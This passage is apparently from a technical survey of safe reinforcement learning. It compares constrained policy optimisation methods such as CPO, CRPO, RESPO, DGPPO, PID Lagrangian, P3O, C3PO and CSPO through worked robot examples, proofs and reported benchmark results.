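Let $h = -g_c$ be the direction that reduces cost. If the angle between $g_r$ and $h$ is at most 90 degrees, PCRPO takes a weighted average of the two. If the angle is larger, the objectives conflict, and it first removes from each vector the part that opposes the other:

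$$g_r^+ = g_r - \frac{g_r \cdot h}{\|h\|^2}\,h, \qquad h^+ = h - \frac{h \cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r.$$

To first order, a step along $g_r^+$ doesn't affect the cost and a step along $h^+$ doesn't affect the reward. For example, if $g_r = (1, 0)$ and $h = (-2.4, 1.8)$, their plain average is $(-0.7, 0.9)$, which lowers the reward because $h$ is three times as long as $g_r$. The average of $g_r^+ = (0.36, 0.48)$ and $h^+ = (0, 1.8)$ is $(0.18, 1.14)$, which improves both objectives.

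Gu and colleagues argue for the projection on the grounds that, when the objectives conflict, it gives a longer combined vector than plain averaging. Length alone is not much of an advantage, because if $g_r$ and $h$ are equally long, both averages point in the same direction, and an algorithm that scales its steps to the trust region would take the same step with either. The projection helps when one gradient is much longer than the other and would otherwise override it. If the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both projections are zero and the policy does not move, so an unsafe policy would need a step on cost alone.

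According to Wagner and colleagues, CRPO and PCRPO both tend to reduce cost almost exclusively when violations are frequent. This is plausible for CRPO, whose rule requires it. But they tested neither algorithm in their experiments, and they note that the code is not public.

### Ranking candidates by cost

Phase one can also use a method that needs no gradients. The cross-entropy method draws many candidate policies from a probability distribution, keeps the best few, fits the distribution to those, and repeats. In 2018, Wen and Topcu proposed a constrained version that ranks the candidates by cost while too few are feasible.

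Suppose the method draws 100 candidates and keeps 10. If only three are feasible, it keeps the 10 with the lowest cost, whatever their reward. Once there are enough feasible candidates, it can choose among them by reward. Ranking by safety probability would not work at the start, because every candidate would tie at zero. The drawback of ranking by expected cost is that the method has to run every candidate long enough to tell their costs apart.

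Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, apply the cross-entropy method to sequences of actions instead of policies. Their agent learns several neural-network models of its environment, measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ, and accounts for it when planning. Its only safety signal is whether a violation has occurred. They report that in Safety Gym the agent commits far fewer violations than earlier methods and needs several orders of magnitude less data than constrained model-free methods. Most of the saving in data probably comes from the learned models, since the agent can try action sequences in them without running the robot.

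### How recovery can avoid the task

Wagner and colleagues give a small example in which CPO reaches zero cost but never finds the best safe policy. In robot terms, the agent first decides whether to enter a corridor, where it earns a reward of 1. Inside, it either drives onto a patch, at a cost of 1, or steers around it. The best policy always enters and steers around the patch.

Let $p$ be the probability that the robot enters the corridor, and $u$ the probability that it drives onto the patch once inside. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward is $p$ and the expected cost is $pu$. The robot can lower the cost by learning to steer around the patch, which reduces $u$, or by staying out of the corridor, which reduces $p$. Only the first is useful, but a recovery step does not take reward into account.

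Suppose both probabilities start strictly between 0 and 1, and the cost limit is zero. The proof that $p$ never rises has two steps.

First, CPO never leaves recovery. Wagner and colleagues measure the KL divergence from the old policy to the new one, which is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the old one sometimes takes. Every policy in the trust region therefore has positive $p$ and $u$, so its cost is positive.

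Second, a recovery step never increases $p$. Suppose it changed $p$ to a larger value $p'$ and $u$ to $u'$. Keeping $u'$ but restoring the old $p$ would lower the cost from $p'u'$ to $pu'$ and reduce the divergence. The original step was therefore not the best one for reducing cost, which contradicts the definition of recovery.

The expected reward can therefore never exceed the initial $p$, and it ends up lower, although a reward of 1 is possible without any violation. With very small natural-gradient steps, the odds of entering, $p/(1-p)$, finish at $(1-u_0)$ times their initial value, where $u_0$ is the initial chance of driving onto the patch. If $p$ starts at 0.5, it falls to a third when $u_0$ is 0.5 and to 0.09 when $u_0$ is 0.9. The worse the robot drives at the start, the more it learns to avoid the corridor, even though a good driver could use it safely.

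This proof covers the exact update, but the estimates in CPO's practical version don't remove the problem. CPO predicts the new cost from the states that the old policy visits, which here gives $p'u + pu' - pu$. This is at most zero only if $p'/p + u'/u \le 1$, so $p$ still can't rise. A line search that accepts any reduction in cost might let it rise.

The problem also depends on the limit being exactly zero. CRPO avoids it because it has a tolerance, $\eta$. Once $pu$ is below $\eta$, reward steps raise $p$ and leave $u$ unchanged. When the cost exceeds $\eta$ again, a cost step lowers the log-odds of entering only $u$ times as much as it lowers the log-odds of driving onto the patch. With $u = 0.03$, each reward step raises the log-odds of entering about 33 times as much as each cost step lowers them. Over many updates, $p$ approaches 1, and $u$ is small enough to keep the cost near or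 below $\eta$. A small positive limit would also allow CPO to raise $p$.

### Whether cost has to rise for a while

A common argument against cost-only updates is that a cautious policy can improve only by becoming less safe for a while. A robot that has stopped entering the corridor would have to enter it again, and cause some violations, before it could learn to drive there.

In a finite problem, the cost never has to rise on the way to a safe policy. Suppose the robot tosses a biased coin before each run, follows the best safe policy with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise follows its current policy. Its expected cost is then $(1-\alpha)$ times the current one. Wagner and colleagues use the fact that a single policy can visit the same states and take the same actions as often as this mixture does. Gradually increasing $\alpha$ therefore gives a path from the current policy to the best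 safe one along which the cost never rises.

This path is hard to follow because the best safe policy is unknown. Suppose the robot enters the corridor with probability $p = 0.01$ and, once there, drives onto the patch with probability $u = 0.5$. Moving along the path to $\alpha = 0.1$ requires raising $p$ to 0.109 and reducing $u$ to 0.04 at the same time. But a batch of 200 episodes contains only two visits to the corridor on average, and 13% of batches contain none. Two visits are not enough to justify such a large change in how the robot drives there.

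If the robot temporarily entered in a fifth of its episodes, it would make 40 visits per batch. About 20 of these would end on the patch at first, raising the cost from 0.005 to 0.1 per episode. But the robot would soon have enough data to learn which action is safe. A recovery step would never raise $p$ in this way, though CRPO with a tolerance of 0.1 would permit the increase.

Neural networks add a second reason for a temporary rise. The coin-toss argument assumes that the policy can change its behaviour in each state separately. In a network, the same weights affect many states, and the robot may start entering the corridor before it learns to steer.

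### When lost reward is acceptable

In the corridor example, recovery sacrifices reward but not safety. Wagner and colleagues prove that, in any finite problem, the expected cost reaches its lowest possible value if the updates are exact and always reduce cost as much as the trust region allows. If a violation would injure somebody and the reward is a slightly faster delivery, a designer may gladly settle for a third of the reward. On some of the harder Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPO and C-TRPO were also safer than the method Wagner and colleagues propose, although their rewards were mostly negative.

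Recovery is also attractive when violations during training do harm, because each step makes the largest predicted reduction in cost that the trust region allows. A method that reduces cost less per step would usually need more updates to reach the first feasible policy, and would therefore cause more violations along the way.

These arguments are weaker if the robot can be safe by doing nothing. A wheeled robot that stays at its starting point has no collisions, but its designer can achieve that by switching it off, so training is worthwhile only if the policy also does some of the task. For a walking robot that has to keep its balance, even a policy with zero cost and little reward may be hard to find, and cost-only updates are a reasonable way to look for it.

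A designer might also use recovery first and train for reward afterwards. This works best if recovery stops early, because the longer the robot trains on cost alone, the less often it may visit places where it could earn reward, and the less data it has for learning to act safely there.

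## Minimising cost only from states where safety is not assured

CPO and CRPO choose between reward and cost for the whole policy. A robot that handles most of a room well and one corner badly gets the same kind of update everywhere. Other algorithms choose state by state. They first have to learn which states the robot can stay safe from, so that they can optimise reward in those states and reduce cost in the others.

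### Feasible states

Suppose the robot drives along a line, has to stay within 5 units of the centre, and can change its speed by at most 0.5 per unit of time. At position 4, moving outwards at speed 2, it is still within the limit. But it needs a distance of $2^2/(2 \times 0.5) = 4$ to stop, so it will reach position 8 however hard it brakes.

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma et al., 2022) therefore distinguishes safe states from feasible ones. A state is safe if it does not violate the constraint. A policy's *feasible set* contains the states from which that policy never violates the constraint. The largest feasible set, $\mathcal{S}_f$, contains every state from which some policy never violates it. For a robot at position $x$ moving outwards at speed $v$, this means $x + v^2 \le 5$, so at position 4 its speed can be at most 1.

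A robot outside the feasible set can sometimes get back in. After stopping at position 8, it can turn around, and once it is back inside the limit, it can avoid further violations.

The simplest way to use the set is to train two policies. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) describes a method for simulated car racing that does this. The method follows and trains a policy for reward in states it classifies as feasible, and a policy for safety in all other states.

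### Why minimising the worst violation may not bring the robot back

Yu and colleagues train a single policy instead. Their method, reachability-constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL), measures violations with a function $h$ that is positive in unsafe states and at most zero in safe ones. The value $V_h^\pi(s) = \max_t h(s_t)$ is the worst violation on the trajectory from state $s$. With $V_r^\pi(s)$ for the expected discounted reward from $s$, the problem is

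$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[V_r^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s \in \mathcal{S}_f} - V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}_{s \notin \mathcal{S}_f}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_h^\pi(s) \le 0 \text{ in every feasible starting state.}$$

The average is over starting states, and both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

Let $h$ be the robot's distance beyond the limit. If the robot starts at position 4 with speed 2, its worst violation is at least 3, which it achieves by braking as hard as it can. From position 8 it could then drive back or stay there forever. Both choices have a worst violation of 3, so both are optimal, and the objective doesn't favour driving back. The two choices also tie under the discounted version of $V_h$ that Yu and colleagues use in training.

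The training signal is also weak. If $h$ is 1 on a dangerous patch and 0 elsewhere, a run with 12 violations has the same worst violation as a run with 40.

Adding up the costs breaks the tie. Ganai, Gao and Herbert explain why in the undiscounted case. The robot's total cost is finite if it enters the feasible set and stays safe from then on, but infinite if it never enters, because it keeps committing violations. A policy that minimises total cost therefore brings the robot back to the feasible set whenever possible. In the example, the robot can be back within the limit after about 7 units of time outside it.

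### Estimating the chance of a violation

Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, build a method on this, called RESPO. It also allows for chance in the environment and the policy, so it replaces the yes-or-no question of feasibility with a probability. Let $\phi^\pi(s)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ commits a violation in state $s$ or later. It satisfies

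$$\phi^\pi(s) = \max\big\{\mathbb{1}_{s \text{ unsafe}},\; \mathbb{E}_{s'}[\phi^\pi(s')]\big\},$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If $s$ is unsafe, the probability is 1. Otherwise it is the average over next states. A safe state that leads with probability 0.3 to a state where $\phi^\pi = 0.5$, and otherwise to a feasible one, has $\phi^\pi = 0.15$.

Let $\phi^*(s)$ be this probability under a policy with the lowest possible expected cumulative cost. RESPO's objective is

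$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[V_r^\pi(s)\,(1-\phi^*(s)) - V_c^\pi(s)\,\phi^*(s)\big],$$

subject to $V_c^\pi(s) = 0$ with probability $1 - \phi^*(s)$. In a deterministic environment $\phi^*$ is 0 or 1, so the policy maximises reward without violations from feasible starting states and minimises cumulative cost from the others. With chance involved, a starting state with $\phi^* = 0.2$ gives reward a weight of 0.8 and cost a weight of 0.2.

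The definition of $\phi^*$ shares a weakness of expected cost, which can be lower for a policy that is more likely to cause a violation. In the earlier example with two routes, the strip has the lower expected cost but causes a violation in every run. Therefore $\phi^* = 1$ at the start and the objective favours the strip, although the ledge is safe in 80% of runs. Ganai, Gao and Herbert's survey instead describes the optimal function as the lowest achievable probability of a violation, which would be 0.2 here. The two definitions give the same set of feasible states but different values in the other states.

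### The objective used in training

Nobody knows $\phi^*$ before training, so RESPO learns an estimate $p(s)$. It moves $p(s)$ towards 1 in unsafe states and towards $\gamma\,p(s')$ in safe ones, much like the discounted first-hit value of Simsir and colleagues. The policy then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\big(-V_r^\pi(s) + \lambda V_c^\pi(s)\big)(1-p(s)) + V_c^\pi(s)\,p(s)\Big],$$

while the multiplier $\lambda$ rises for as long as states with $p < 1$ have a positive expected cost.

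Reward has weight $1-p$ and cost has weight $\lambda(1-p) + p$. Relative to reward, cost therefore counts

$$\lambda + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

times as much, which is the multiplier plus the estimated odds of a violation. With $\lambda = 5$, this is 5.25 in a state with $p = 0.2$ and 14 in a state with $p = 0.9$.

The estimate $p$ should describe the safest policy, which may not be the current one. RESPO therefore updates $p$ more slowly than the policy and the critics, but faster than $\lambda$. If a bad update makes the policy unsafe in a state where it was previously safe, $p$ stays low for a while, and RESPO continues to require zero cost there.

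### When every state seems certain to lead to a violation

If $p(s) = 1$ everywhere, the reward term and the constraint both disappear. What remains is

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[V_c^\pi(s)\big] = \min_\pi J_c(\pi),$$

and $\lambda$ stops changing because its update is multiplied by $1-p$. RESPO then only reduces expected cumulative cost, like a recovery step in CPO. If $p(s) = 0$ everywhere, it becomes an ordinary multiplier method with a cost limit of zero.

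A starting policy that violates safety in every run is close to the first case, but some states still have a low $p$. These are the states where a violation is certain but far enough ahead to be heavily discounted, and the states after a run's last violation. If the robot crosses a patch at step 10 and then drives over clean floor for 90 steps, RESPO can already improve reward on the clean floor, whereas a recovery step would ignore reward there.

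This may also help with the corridor, where recovery taught the robot to stay outside. Suppose it enters with probability 0.5 and, once inside, drives onto the patch with probability 0.9. Ignoring discounting, $p = 0.45$ at the entrance. Entering earns 1 and costs $u$, the current chance of driving onto the patch, so the update favours entering if

$$u < \frac{1}{\lambda + 0.45/0.55}.$$

The threshold is 0.55 with $\lambda = 1$ and 0.17 with $\lambda = 5$. The robot at first learns to stay out, as it does with CPO. Once it drives well enough inside, it goes back in for the reward, unless $\lambda$ has grown too large by then.

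### The guarantee of returning to the feasible set

Ganai and colleagues prove that the optimal policy of the deterministic objective returns to its feasible set whenever some policy can, if the discount factor is close enough to 1. The proof compares two bounds. Let violations cost between $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ per step, and suppose that some policy can reach a feasible state in $n$ steps. Returning then costs at most

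$$H_{\max}\,\frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the robot never returns, it has to commit a violation at least once every $w$ steps for some $w$, which costs at least

$$H_{\min}\,\frac{\gamma^w}{1-\gamma^w}.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the cost of returning stays below $nH_{\max}$ while the cost of never returning grows without limit, so returning has the lower cost once $\gamma$ is close enough to 1.

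How close to 1 is close enough? Suppose the robot can either cross a patch for 12 steps to reach permanently safe floor, or circle where it is and touch a patch once every 50 steps. Each step on a patch is a violation and costs 1.

| Discount factor | Cost of crossing now | Cost of circling forever |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 11.4 | 1.5 |
| 0.999 | 11.9 | 19.5 |

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value used in the paper's experiments, the lowest-cost policy circles forever. A designer who relies on the guarantee has to account for the widest patch and the longest gap between violations when choosing $\gamma$.

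The proof also assumes that the gaps between violations have a maximum length $w$. This is true in a finite deterministic problem, because a fixed policy eventually repeats a loop. With continuous states, the gaps could keep growing. The guarantee doesn't cover random environments, and it applies to the exact optimum, which training may not find.

A separate theorem shows that training converges to a locally optimal policy in finite problems. The theorem requires each learning rate to become negligible compared with the next faster one. In the experiments, the rates for the critics, the policy, $p$ and $\lambda$ started at 0.001, 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00005. All four decayed to zero over training, so the ratio between successive rates probably stayed between about 2 and 3.

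### What RESPO achieved in experiments

Ganai and colleagues first tested re-entry on the robot that moves along a line, with limits of 5 on both position and speed and a cost of 1 for every step outside them. From a safe but infeasible starting state, RESPO's policy returned the robot to the feasible set, but RCRL's did not. This cost puts RCRL at a disadvantage because its estimated worst violation is close to 1 throughout the infeasible region. Yu and colleagues used a graded $h$ on the same system, which at least gives RCRL a signal to brake.

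The main comparison covered six simulated tasks, with five training runs per algorithm and about 9 million steps per run. The seven competing safe algorithms included RCRL, CRPO and a multiplier method based on PPO, a popular policy-gradient algorithm. Most of the results are learning curves.

| Task | RESPO's reward among the safe algorithms | RESPO's violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah running forwards | highest | none |
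| Ball running under a speed limit | among the highest | almost none |
| Drone circling, with 5% noise | second to the multiplier method | almost none |
| Point robot pressing buttons | second to RCRL | less than a third of RCRL's |
| Car driving to goals | highest | some |
| Arm reaching for a point | good | second lowest |

The comparison of violations is somewhat unfair to the multiplier method and the other competitors with a positive cost limit, since they are designed to incur cost up to that limit. Ganai and colleagues therefore also ran the multiplier method with a limit of zero on four of the tasks. It had few violations but earned almost no reward. On the same tasks, they gave RCRL the learned probability $p$ but kept its worst-violation objective, and its costs were very high. These results are fairly direct evidence that minimising cumulative cost matters outside the feasible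 set, and that a zero limit in every state is too restrictive. They are weaker evidence about the safety probability, since the paper measures average cumulative cost and not the share of runs without violations.

### Letting reward count only for acceptable actions

Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, make the choice for each sampled action. Their algorithm, DGPPO, trains teams of robots that have to avoid collisions, where each robot senses only what is nearby. It relies on a *control barrier function* $B$, which is at most zero where the robot can stay safe. With their settings, an action is acceptable if

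$$B(s') \le 0.7\,B(s).$$

If $B(s) = -1$, the next value must be $-0.7$ or lower, so an action may use at most 30% of the safety margin. If every action meets the condition, $B$ never becomes positive.

DGPPO learns $B$ as the worst future violation under the policy's most likely actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy, this value is a valid barrier function. Let $C = \max\{0,\, B(s') - 0.7\,B(s)\}$ be the amount by which an action misses the condition. In terms of reward, the policy gradient then weights the action by

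$$\begin{cases} A_r & \text{if } C = 0,\\ -\nu\,C & \text{if } C > 0,\end{cases}$$

where $A_r$ is the reward advantage and $\nu$ is the weight on safety. The weight starts at 1 to encourage exploration, doubles to 2 halfway through training, and doubles again to 4 after three quarters.

DGPPO does not minimise cumulative cost, since $C$ measures only how far a single action misses the condition. When Zhang and colleagues instead minimised the sum of future values of $C$, performance improved much more slowly on a task in which robots push a package from the inside. They explain that the robots also avoided states where the condition was hard to meet, which was unnecessarily cautious. Since $B$ already accounts for future violations, counting them again in the sum adds little except caution.

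Although $B$ is a worst-case value like RCRL's, comparing it between consecutive states can give the robot an incentive to return. For the robot at rest 3 units beyond its limit, staying put gives $C = 3 - 2.1 = 0.9$. Moving back by 0.1 gives $C = 0.8$, provided the policy wouldn't drive outwards again. This difference would disappear if the violation measure were only 0 or 1. Zhang and colleagues do not prove that the robot gets back.

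On the package task, a CRPO-style version that switched for the whole policy, improving reward only when the condition held across all sampled states, was safe but performed the task much worse than switching state by state. With several robots, at least one nearly always fails the condition in some sampled state, so the whole-policy version is rarely updated to improve reward.

Across seven tasks with three robots each, DGPPO used the same settings throughout and had safety rates near 100%, with the best task performance among methods that were this safe. The safety rate is the share of robots that stay safe for a whole run. Policies trained with 8 robots still had a rate of 98.5% with 512 robots, which means that nearly 8 robots per run were unsafe on average. If failures were independent, all 512 robots would stay safe in only about one run in 2,300.

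### Errors in the learned boundary

All of these methods depend on an estimate of where safety is achievable, and if the estimate is wrong, the algorithm applies the wrong objective in some states. In the example of the robot on a line, the highest outward speed at the centre from which the robot can still stop in time is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. If the learned boundary is at 2.5, the algorithm trains for reward at speeds from which the robot will overshoot the limit by up to 1.25. If the boundary is at 2.0, the robot stays safe but ignores reward at some speeds it could have used, which is clearly the lesser error when the constraint is hard.

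Ganai and colleagues argue that RESPO corrects both kinds of error. If RESPO mistakes an infeasible state for a feasible one, the robot commits a violation after visiting it, and $p$ rises. If RESPO mistakes a feasible state for an infeasible one, the policy learns to avoid violations there, and $p$ falls. This argument is reasonable for states that the robot visits often, but less convincing for states it has learned to avoid, because their estimates receive few corrections.

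In the meantime, $\lambda$ limits the damage. If violations are certain from a state but $p$ is only 0.2, cost still counts 5.25 times as much as reward when $\lambda = 5$. For cost always to take priority, Ganai and colleagues show that it is enough for $\lambda$ to exceed

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^T H_\Delta P_{\min}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward per step, $T$ is the episode length, $H_\Delta$ is the smallest difference between two costs, and $P_{\min}$ is the smallest probability of reaching a sampled state. Even if $R_{\max}$, $H_\Delta$ and $P_{\min}$ are all 1, this is about 2.3 million for 1,000 steps and $\gamma = 0.99$. A multiplier that large would leave reward with almost no influence wherever any cost remained.

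DGPPO has no such protection, because it judges an action that wrongly passes the test on reward alone. Its margin helps a little, but the margin shrinks near the boundary, so small errors matter most there. A robot that keeps $B$ at $-1$ passes with 0.3 to spare, while one that keeps $B$ at $-0.1$ passes with only 0.03 to spare.

Experiments on both methods confirm that the estimate matters. Making RESPO's $p$ learn 10 or 100 times faster or slower reduced reward on two Safety Gym tasks. According to Ganai and colleagues, $p$ follows the current policy instead of the safest one if it learns too fast, and $\lambda$ has time to grow too large if $p$ learns too slowly. For DGPPO, replacing the learned barrier with a hand-designed one lowered the safety rate on the package task. Learning the barrier from randomly sampled actions, instead of the most likely ones, worsened safety and task performance.

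Rare violations are the hardest to learn. A state that leads to a violation once in 1,000 visits will probably look safe for the first few hundred, so both methods would train mainly for reward there.

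## Penalties, multipliers and cost limits that tighten during training

Another way to handle an unsafe policy is to keep optimising reward but give cost more weight while the policy exceeds the cost limit. Most of these methods differ in how they set the weight, and one changes the limit instead.

### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

The *Lagrangian* combines reward and cost in one objective,

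$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $\lambda \ge 0$ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $r_t - \lambda c_t$. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + K\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big\}.$$

The multiplier rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, at a speed set by the learning rate $K$.

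Suppose an untrained policy has an expected cost of 10, the limit is 1, $\lambda$ starts at 0 and $K = 0.2$. For simplicity, assume that in each update the reward term raises the expected cost by 2 and the cost term lowers it by $\lambda$, but never below zero. The two terms balance when $\lambda = 2$.

| Update | Cost before | New $\lambda$ | Change in cost | Cost after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
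| 1 | 10.0 | 1.8 | +0.2 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 3.6 | −1.6 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 5.2 | −3.2 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 5.4 | 6.0 | −4.0 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 6.1 | −1.4 | 0 |

In the first update, the reward term still outweighs the cost term, and the cost rises slightly. The cost term dominates from the second update on. But $\lambda$ keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks at three times the balancing value just as the cost reaches the limit. The fifth update then overshoots, and the cost falls to zero.

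While the cost is zero, $\lambda$ falls by only 0.2 per update, so reward has too little weight for another 20 updates. Then $\lambda$ drops below 2 and the cost starts to rise. The cost passes the limit at update 29 and peaks at twice the limit at update 32.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel explain the delay in terms of control theory in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, which engineers call integral control, and its curve lags the cost curve by a quarter of a cycle. They saw oscillation or overshoot that settled slowly in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. They also note that the method's convergence proofs require $\lambda$ to change more slowly than the policy, which allows many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

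### PID control of the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues add two terms, which turns the rule into a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller:

$$\lambda = \max\big\{0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\big\}.$$

Here $\Delta = J_c - d$ is the current excess, $I$ is the running sum of excesses (kept at zero or above), and $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term responds immediately and shrinks as soon as the cost falls. The derivative term responds to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit.

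With $K_P = 0.5$, $K_I = 0.2$ and $K_D = 0$, the multiplier in the example starts at 6.3, when the cost is highest, and then declines. The cost is below the limit after three updates. The cost stays at zero for only three updates. When it rises again, it exceeds the limit by about 7% instead of 100%.

In their experiments, adding the proportional term reduced total violations during training in all four environments, over a wide range of $K_I$. A very large $K_I$ also removed the oscillations, but the multiplier then swung between extremes and returns fell. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one of the harder tasks.

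*Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a method for almost-sure safety, reports a less favourable independent test of PID control. It found no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier, even after considerable tuning. In a task where a car had to drive to goals, the average cost was 13.7 with PID control and 16.7 without it, but the 99th percentile was higher with PID control (83 compared with 64).

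### Why a zero limit is different

When $d = 0$, the multiplier's increment is $K J_c$, which is never negative. The multiplier therefore never falls, so any overshoot is permanent.

In the example with a zero limit, the cost reaches zero after four updates and $\lambda$ stays at 6.5, although 2 would be enough. Starting at $\lambda = 5$ raises the final value to 8.0. Reducing $K$ to 0.02 lowers it to 4.4, but the cost first climbs to 16.7 and takes 18 updates to reach zero. PID control helps a little, leaving $\lambda$ at 3.3, because the proportional term disappears along with the cost, but the integral term still can't fall.

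A real policy is also unlikely to reach a cost of exactly zero. If it settles at 0.05 violations per episode, $\lambda$ grows by 0.01 per update, or 10 over 1,000 updates, and the reward gradually loses influence over the policy.

The robot has to enter a corridor to earn a reward of 1. If it drives onto the patch inside with probability $u$, entering is worth $1 - \lambda u$. This is negative when $u = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 6.5$, so the robot learns to stay out. If the limit were positive, staying out would lower $\lambda$ until entering was worthwhile again, but with a limit of zero, $\lambda$ never falls. This may explain why the multiplier method earned almost no reward when Ganai and colleagues set its limit to zero.

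### Fixed penalties

The delay disappears if the weight on cost is high from the start. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, do this with an algorithm called P3O. Let $L_r(\pi)$ and $L_c(\pi)$ be the predicted changes in reward and cost from the current policy $\pi_k$. Up to scaling, each update maximises

$$L_r(\pi) - \kappa\,\max\big\{0,\; J_c(\pi_k) + L_c(\pi) - d\big\}.$$

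The penalty applies only to predicted cost above the limit, so a feasible policy trains on reward alone. Like PPO, the algorithm limits the size of each step by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion.

In the example with a limit of 1, $\kappa = 6$ reduces the cost from 10 to 6, then to 2, and then to the limit, where the penalty no longer applies. With $\kappa = 1$, the cost rises by 1 at every update and the policy never becomes feasible.

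Zhang and colleagues prove that the penalised update has the same solutions as the constrained one if $\kappa$ is at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier. (It should be strictly larger, because at equality a policy over the limit can tie with the best feasible one.) They also show that the worst-case error from predicting with old data grows in proportion to $\kappa$, so a very large value is also unsafe. They suggest raising $\kappa$ in stages up to a cap, or rescaling the advantages so that one value works across tasks.

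On a task in which a four-legged robot runs in a circle, with a cost limit of 50, P3O reached a reward of 254 and a cost of 46. A plain multiplier reached a reward of 190 and a cost of 28. In a navigation task, P3O started above the hazard limit and ended within it. *End-to-End Humanoid Robot Safe and Comfortable Locomotion Policy* (2025) trains a walking robot using a version of P3O with a separate $\kappa$ for each constraint.

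When the cost limit is zero, the maximum in P3O's penalty has no effect if the predicted cost is accurate, because cost is never negative. P3O then maximises $J_r - \kappa J_c$, which is the fixed penalty that OpenAI warned about in its Safety Gym post. The weight $\kappa$ can no longer grow without bound, but the designer has to guess its value.

In some problems, no finite penalty weight is large enough to bring the cost to zero. Suppose a robot that exceeds a speed limit by $x$ earns a reward of $x$ and incurs a cost of $x^2$. Under a penalty of $\kappa$ per unit of cost, its best choice is $x = 1/(2\kappa)$, so it still speeds a little however large $\kappa$ is. An indicator cost of 1 for any speeding avoids this, since any $\kappa$ above the largest possible gain from speeding is enough. If a problem has finitely many states and actions and a zero-cost policy exists, some finite $\kappa$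 always works, because reward and cost are both linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state.

### C3PO and the central path

P3O lets a feasible policy go straight to the cost limit. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) argues that a neural network may get stuck at a poor local optimum if it reaches the limit too early. Its algorithm, C3PO, approaches the limit gradually.

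In an interior-point method, each weight on the logarithmic barrier has its own best policy. As the weight shrinks, these intermediate solutions form a *central path* from the interior of the feasible set to the best feasible policy. C3PO approximates this path by changing where P3O's penalty starts. Let $b = d - J_c(\pi_k)$ be the current margin. The penalty is

$$\kappa\,\max\big\{0,\; L_c(\pi) - \min\{b,\, w b\}\big\}, \qquad 0 < w < 1.$$

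With $w = 0.05$, the value used in the experiments, each update can raise the cost by 5% of the remaining margin without a penalty. If the cost is 15 and the limit is 25, the first update can add 0.5 and the second 0.475, so halving the margin takes about 14 updates.

Milosevic and colleagues trained C3PO on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. It met the limit on six, often by a wide margin. It exceeded the limit on the other two, with a cost of 38 when a point robot drove to goals and 53 when a car pressed buttons. CPO also exceeded the limit on these two tasks, but by less, with costs of 28 and 34. The results therefore support C3PO more strongly for locomotion than for navigation among hazards.

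For an infeasible policy, $b$ is negative, the minimum equals $b$, and C3PO becomes P3O. If the cost limit is zero, no policy has a positive margin, so there is no central path to follow.

### Scaling the correction by steepness

A fixed weight on cost can be too strong in one part of training and too weak in another. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) therefore adjusts the weight according to how much a small change in the policy's parameters alters the cost.

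Let $e = J_c - d$ be the excess and $g_c$ the cost gradient. To a linear approximation, the smallest change in the weights that removes the excess is

$$\Delta\theta = -\frac{e}{\|g_c\|^2}\,g_c.$$

CSPO aims for a fraction $\alpha$ of this change, because removing the whole excess at once would be too aggressive with noisy gradients. It does so through a penalty that raises the effective multiplier to

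$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \frac{\alpha\,\max\{0, e\}}{\|g_c\|^2 + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With an excess of 9 and $\alpha = 0.3$, the addition is 0.3 if the gradient has length 3, and 30 if it has length 0.3. A plain gradient step with a learning rate of 1 is then predicted to remove 2.7 units of cost in both cases. The addition depends on the current excess, so it has no delay, and it vanishes once the policy is feasible.

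Belouadah and colleagues compared CSPO with 11 other algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs each. CSPO's average cost was within the limit on every task. On the four navigation tasks, it earned more reward than any other algorithm that met the limit. On the goal task with the point robot, it earned 23.8, compared with 21.8 for a plain multiplier and 6.4 for PID control. But on the half-cheetah task it earned about 2,010, while another algorithm that met the limit earned 2,870.

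They also measured how many training epochs CSPO took to return below the limit after a violation. For the humanoid, it took 2.3 epochs where the constraint was flat and 6.2 where it was steep, with almost no loss of reward in either case. Their measure of how often violations occur leaves out the first 30% of training, so it gives little information about how long an unsafe starting policy takes to become feasible.

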